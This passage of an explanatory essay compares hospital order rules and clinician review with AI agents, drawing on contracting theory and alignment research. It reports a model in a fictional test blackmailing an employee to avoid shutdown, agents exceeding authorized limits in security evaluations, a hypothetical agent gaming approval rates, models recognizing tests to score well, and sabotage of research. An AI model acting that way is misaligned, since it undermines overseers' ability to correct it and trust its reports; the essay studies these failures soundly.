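The inattentive reviewer here rejects 37 drafts more or less at random, perhaps to look diligent. Similarly, when a programmer approves nearly every command that a coding agent proposes, the programmer may have stopped reading, or the commands may be fine.

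As agents improve, the doctors who review their drafts find it harder to stay attentive. If only 3 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, a doctor who reviews 20 a day sees an error about once every 17 working days. TechTarget reported that Judy Faulkner, Epic's chief executive, listed "never gets tired" as one of AI's strengths, but the doctor who approves its drafts does get tired, and weeks of correct drafts give that doctor reason to trust the next one. The Philadelphia drug block lost some of its effect after three months, so results from the first months of a closely watched program may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors over time.

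A hospital could measure reviewers' attention directly by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. If a reviewer approved a planted order, the software would have to cancel it before it reached a pharmacy, much as clinicians cancel Leapfrog's test orders. If reviewers stopped 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate at which they stop such errors would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to show whether the review is a working safeguard or a formality.

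The test has its own biases. Planting many errors makes them more common than usual, and reviewers who expect them may read more carefully than they normally would. The choice of errors matters even more, because a tenfold overdose is easy to plant but also fairly easy to spot. For Utah's program, the test should also include patients whose doctors had stopped the drug but whose interviews with the AI gave no sign of it. If reviewers approved nearly all of those cases, telling them to pay more attention wouldn't help, and the state would have a good reason to reconsider whether to require the full record.

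## Rules, reasons and judgment in clinicians and AI agents

The hospital evidence comes from rules that applied to doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who usually knew what a rule was for. When a rule was wrong, they could call somebody, work around it or complain. An AI agent under the same rule may do none of these things, so results about clinicians may not hold for agents. Legal and economic theory helps because it separates the limits of written instructions, which affect anyone who follows them, from the abilities of the person or agent following them.

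### Deciding in advance or case by case

A hospital can require nurses to give the first dose of an antibiotic "within one hour" or "promptly". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes such instructions by when somebody decides what they require. The one-hour limit is a rule because the hospital settled its content in advance. "Promptly" is a standard because it has no definite content until a nurse applies it to a patient or a reviewer uses it to judge what the nurse did.

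Rules usually cost more to write, since their authors have to gather information about cases that may never arise. Standards cost more to use, since each person has to work out what they require. A rule therefore saves effort if it applies often enough:

> cases needed to justify a rule = extra time to write it ÷ time it saves per case

The software used a general default, the "next logical" time, to schedule the antibiotic for the man with the infected bile duct. If a committee spends 40 hours choosing default times for all drugs, and each default saves staff 30 seconds per order, the hospital recovers those hours after 4,800 orders. A large hospital soon reaches that number. A special default for infected bile ducts might take four hours to write. If it saves 30 seconds for each of ten patients a year, the hospital needs 48 years to recover that time.

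If time is all that counts, the hospital should set general defaults and rely on staff to handle the rare urgent patient, which is roughly what it did. But the pharmacist's correction only lengthened the delay, so a hospital that relies on staff judgment for exceptions also needs software that lets staff act on that judgment.

The calculation leaves out harm, which matters far more than committee time when a severe infection goes untreated for a day. It also makes the choice between rules and judgment look starker than it is. Kaplow separates when to decide from how much detail to include. "Start antibiotics for a severe infection immediately" is more detailed than the hospital's default, but it is still a rule. The default failed this patient because it was too simple. Critics of rules often make an unfair comparison between a crude rule and a careful judgment.

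AI reduces both terms in the formula, because a language model can draft a detailed rule in minutes and apply a standard to each case in seconds. The choice between rules and standards then depends less on people's time than on which leads to worse mistakes and which mistakes are easier to find.

### Why written instructions have gaps

Some gaps would remain however long the committee worked, according to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short of this, even when they look complete. An agreement to pay $200 for a delivery of peas, for example, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

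Developers have the same trouble with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to collect points by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to list. An order form has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten fields with five options each allow 9,765,625 different orders, and whether a given order is right depends on the patient.

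People can work under incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a worker paid for each box she carries across a room finds a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

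The antibiotic order had a similar gap. The doctors asked for a dose every six hours, but the order did not convey that the first one was urgent, so the software applied a default. With a paper order, a nurse would probably have given the first dose at once, because anyone on the ward would know that the man was in danger.

Gaps have several causes, and most of those that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list have a counterpart in hospitals.

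| Cause of the gap | Hospital case |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | a drug for quitting smoking that later came as a spray for dry eyes |
| Covering it would cost too much | unusual scan angles missing from Pennsylvania's form |
| Whoever enforces the rule cannot observe it | whether a doctor had reconsidered an antibiotic before it lapsed |
| The authors left it for someone else to settle | the call to a pharmacist in the warfarin trial |

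A more careful author could have closed the gap about the spray, but software cannot observe what a doctor has considered, however carefully its rules are written.

In the hospital record, people fill gaps in their instructions less well than the theory suggests. The nurse at UCSF had no instruction about whether to question the 39 tablets, and she apparently trusted the scan. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe common sense as a sense of what a community will punish. On a ward where nurses meet more disapproval for interrupting a busy colleague than for following a screen, common sense can lead a nurse to give the tablets.

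### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that to fill gaps as people do, a machine would have to predict what a community would condemn and count that against the action. Language models have since become good at this prediction. A capable model would predict that people would condemn making a man with a severe infection wait until midnight for his antibiotic.

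Models do not always act on such knowledge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that recognized a norm but gave it too little weight. In a fictional test, the model had learned of an employee's affair and could use it to prevent its own shutdown. It noted that this "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead, on the grounds that its main goal was to serve American interests.

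Clinicians also disregard rules whose purpose they know, as they did when they made up entries for mandatory fields. But a doctor can lose a license or a reputation over a bad order, and most would feel terrible about it. An agent has no license to lose, so its developers have to train it to avoid what a doctor would avoid out of conscience or fear.

A clinician who is unsure can also phone a colleague and learn something that isn't in any record. An agent can ask only through the channels somebody has built for it, and only if it realizes it should ask.

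Having a clinician approve the agent's work supplies only part of what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review economic models that distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to put a decision into effect. A doctor who approves drafts has formal authority over every order, but if she sees only the information the agent gathered, much of the real authority has passed to the agent.

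### Pursuing the score

An agent may also pursue a score and neglect its purpose. Clinicians do this too. Some hospital staff apparently entered false data to stay below the threshold for a block. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from economics that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by their students' test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though the scores are easy to measure.

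Suppose a company trains an order-drafting agent on how often doctors approve its drafts unchanged. Doctors seldom question a familiar dose, so the agent learns to repeat old doses. If a doctor meant to halve a patient's dose of a water pill, the agent would then be more likely to draft the old dose, and its score would rise if she overlooked the mistake. Nobody would have intended this, and the approval rate would be high despite such errors.

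Agents have exceeded their authorized limits during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

### Many copies and cheap tests

An agent works faster than a clinician, and its copies behave alike. Suppose each of 100 doctors has a 5% chance of misreading a policy. About five will misread it, and sooner or later a colleague will notice that they do things differently. If 100 identical copies of one model do the same work with the same 5% risk, either all of them misread the policy or none does. The average number of misreadings is the same, but when every copy is wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Real copies vary a little from run to run, so the contrast is somewhat weaker in practice.

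Uniformity also makes agents much easier to test. A hospital cannot ask a doctor to work through 10,000 old cases, but it can run an agent on them overnight, change an instruction and repeat the test. If the agent made no serious errors in 10,000 representative cases, its true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.03% (3 ÷ 10,000).

AI can also do some of the correcting. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude search the literature, propose training methods and try them on other models. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations, and for each found a fix that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. A fix tuned to a benchmark may do less for cases outside it, much as a hospital can write its rules to suit the Leapfrog test.

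All such results assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. An agent is probably less likely to recognize a test that replays real orders, with their typing errors and missing entries, than one that uses an invented scenario. But a company that relies on replays should check this, because the 0.03% figure is meaningless if the agent can tell which cases are real.

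### Teaching a model the reasons

Since no list of rules covers every case, developers also try to teach models what the rules are for. Anthropic wrote a long document for this purpose, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment instead of "rigid checklists". Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that a model has to understand the reasons behind an instruction to handle unforeseen situations.

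The comparison flatters professionals a little. Hospitals trust their senior doctors and still put hard stops on some of their orders.

A document made of principles can still give a model definite guidance. The legal scholar Yuval Shany points to the definitions, worked examples, ranked priorities and distinction between strong and weak duties in Claude's constitution, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by who gave them, so OpenAI's rules take priority over those of a company using the model, which take priority over a user's. It also sets defaults, some of which users can change.

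The best evidence that reasons help comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training, then put it in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
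| A similar set in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The AI resisted the temptation in every example of both 30-million-token sets, so its choices can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The researchers think the difference comes from the reasoning. To produce the better set, they instructed a model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed that instruction before training. Sonnet 4 may therefore have learned a generally more deferential manner as well as a set of reasons.

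The advice in the last two rows is more relevant to written policies because it barely resembled the test. In that advice, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through a later round of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In realistic conversations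 and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about good behavior scored about the same as one trained on documents about bad behavior.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The later training in the Anthropic experiment targeted harmless behavior, which would tend to reinforce what the documents taught. OpenAI's later training taught reasoning, which did not particularly reinforce what the model had learned about good conduct. The two experiments also used different documents and models. OpenAI's result is still relevant to companies buying agents, because those agents will have had a lot of training in reasoning and completing tasks, which may weaken what they learned about good conduct.

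In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic also cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and had newer models to consider. Kutasov and colleagues themselves do not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting its score if its training rewards that.

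None of this research tested whether a company should put reasons in the policy it gives an agent, but it seems worth trying. If an agent is told only that an antibiotic order lapses after three days without renewal, it lets the order lapse. If it is also told that the rule exists to make doctors reconsider the drug, it might message the doctor on the second day. A hospital could replay old orders with and without the reason in the policy and count how often the agent messages the doctor before the order lapses.

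### The same words, read differently

Reasons and principles leave more to interpretation than rules do, and models differ in how they interpret them. Anthropic describes the values it wants from Claude in one constitution, but each Claude model has had slightly different character training. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary by model and language. It placed the responses on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigor. Anthropic hopes eventually to trace differences between models to differences in training.

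Even one model can be inconsistent. In a test by Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. A company that gives its agent a brand name and personality might want to check whether the agent still behaves as Claude does.

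A standard can therefore change in meaning without anyone editing it, as the amiodarone rule did when the drug's code changed. Suppose a hospital's agent has to refer "unusual" orders to a pharmacist, and the hospital upgrades from a model that refers 3% of orders to one that refers 1%. The policy's wording is the same, but two thirds of the referrals have disappeared, and pharmacists may welcome the lighter workload. The hospital can guard against this by treating a new model as a change to every standard the agent applies, and by rerunning its test cases before the switch.

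### The case for firm rules

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but its *Claude's Constitution* favors rules when errors are serious enough that people need to predict and check what a model will do, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate it. All three conditions can apply to a single medical order.

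Suppose a patient with arthritis writes to a hospital's agent that her specialist wants her to take methotrexate every day. If the agent's instruction is "approve daily methotrexate only when clinically appropriate", it has to weigh her message, and a confident or desperate patient may persuade it. If a rule requires a verified cancer diagnosis in the record, her message makes no difference. The rule will sometimes delay treatment for a patient whose diagnosis nobody has entered yet. But a wrong approval can kill, and a clinician can correct a missing entry the same day.

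An auditor can also check whether a rule was followed by looking up whether the record contained a cancer diagnosis when the order went through. To review a decision about what was "clinically appropriate", the auditor has to rely partly on the agent's account of its reasons, and such accounts are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

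The protection a firm rule gives depends on what enforces it. Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, but the model has to learn them in training like everything else in the document. A policy gate that reads the diagnosis from the record works the same way whatever the model has learned, as long as the agent cannot edit the diagnosis or reach the pharmacy by another route.
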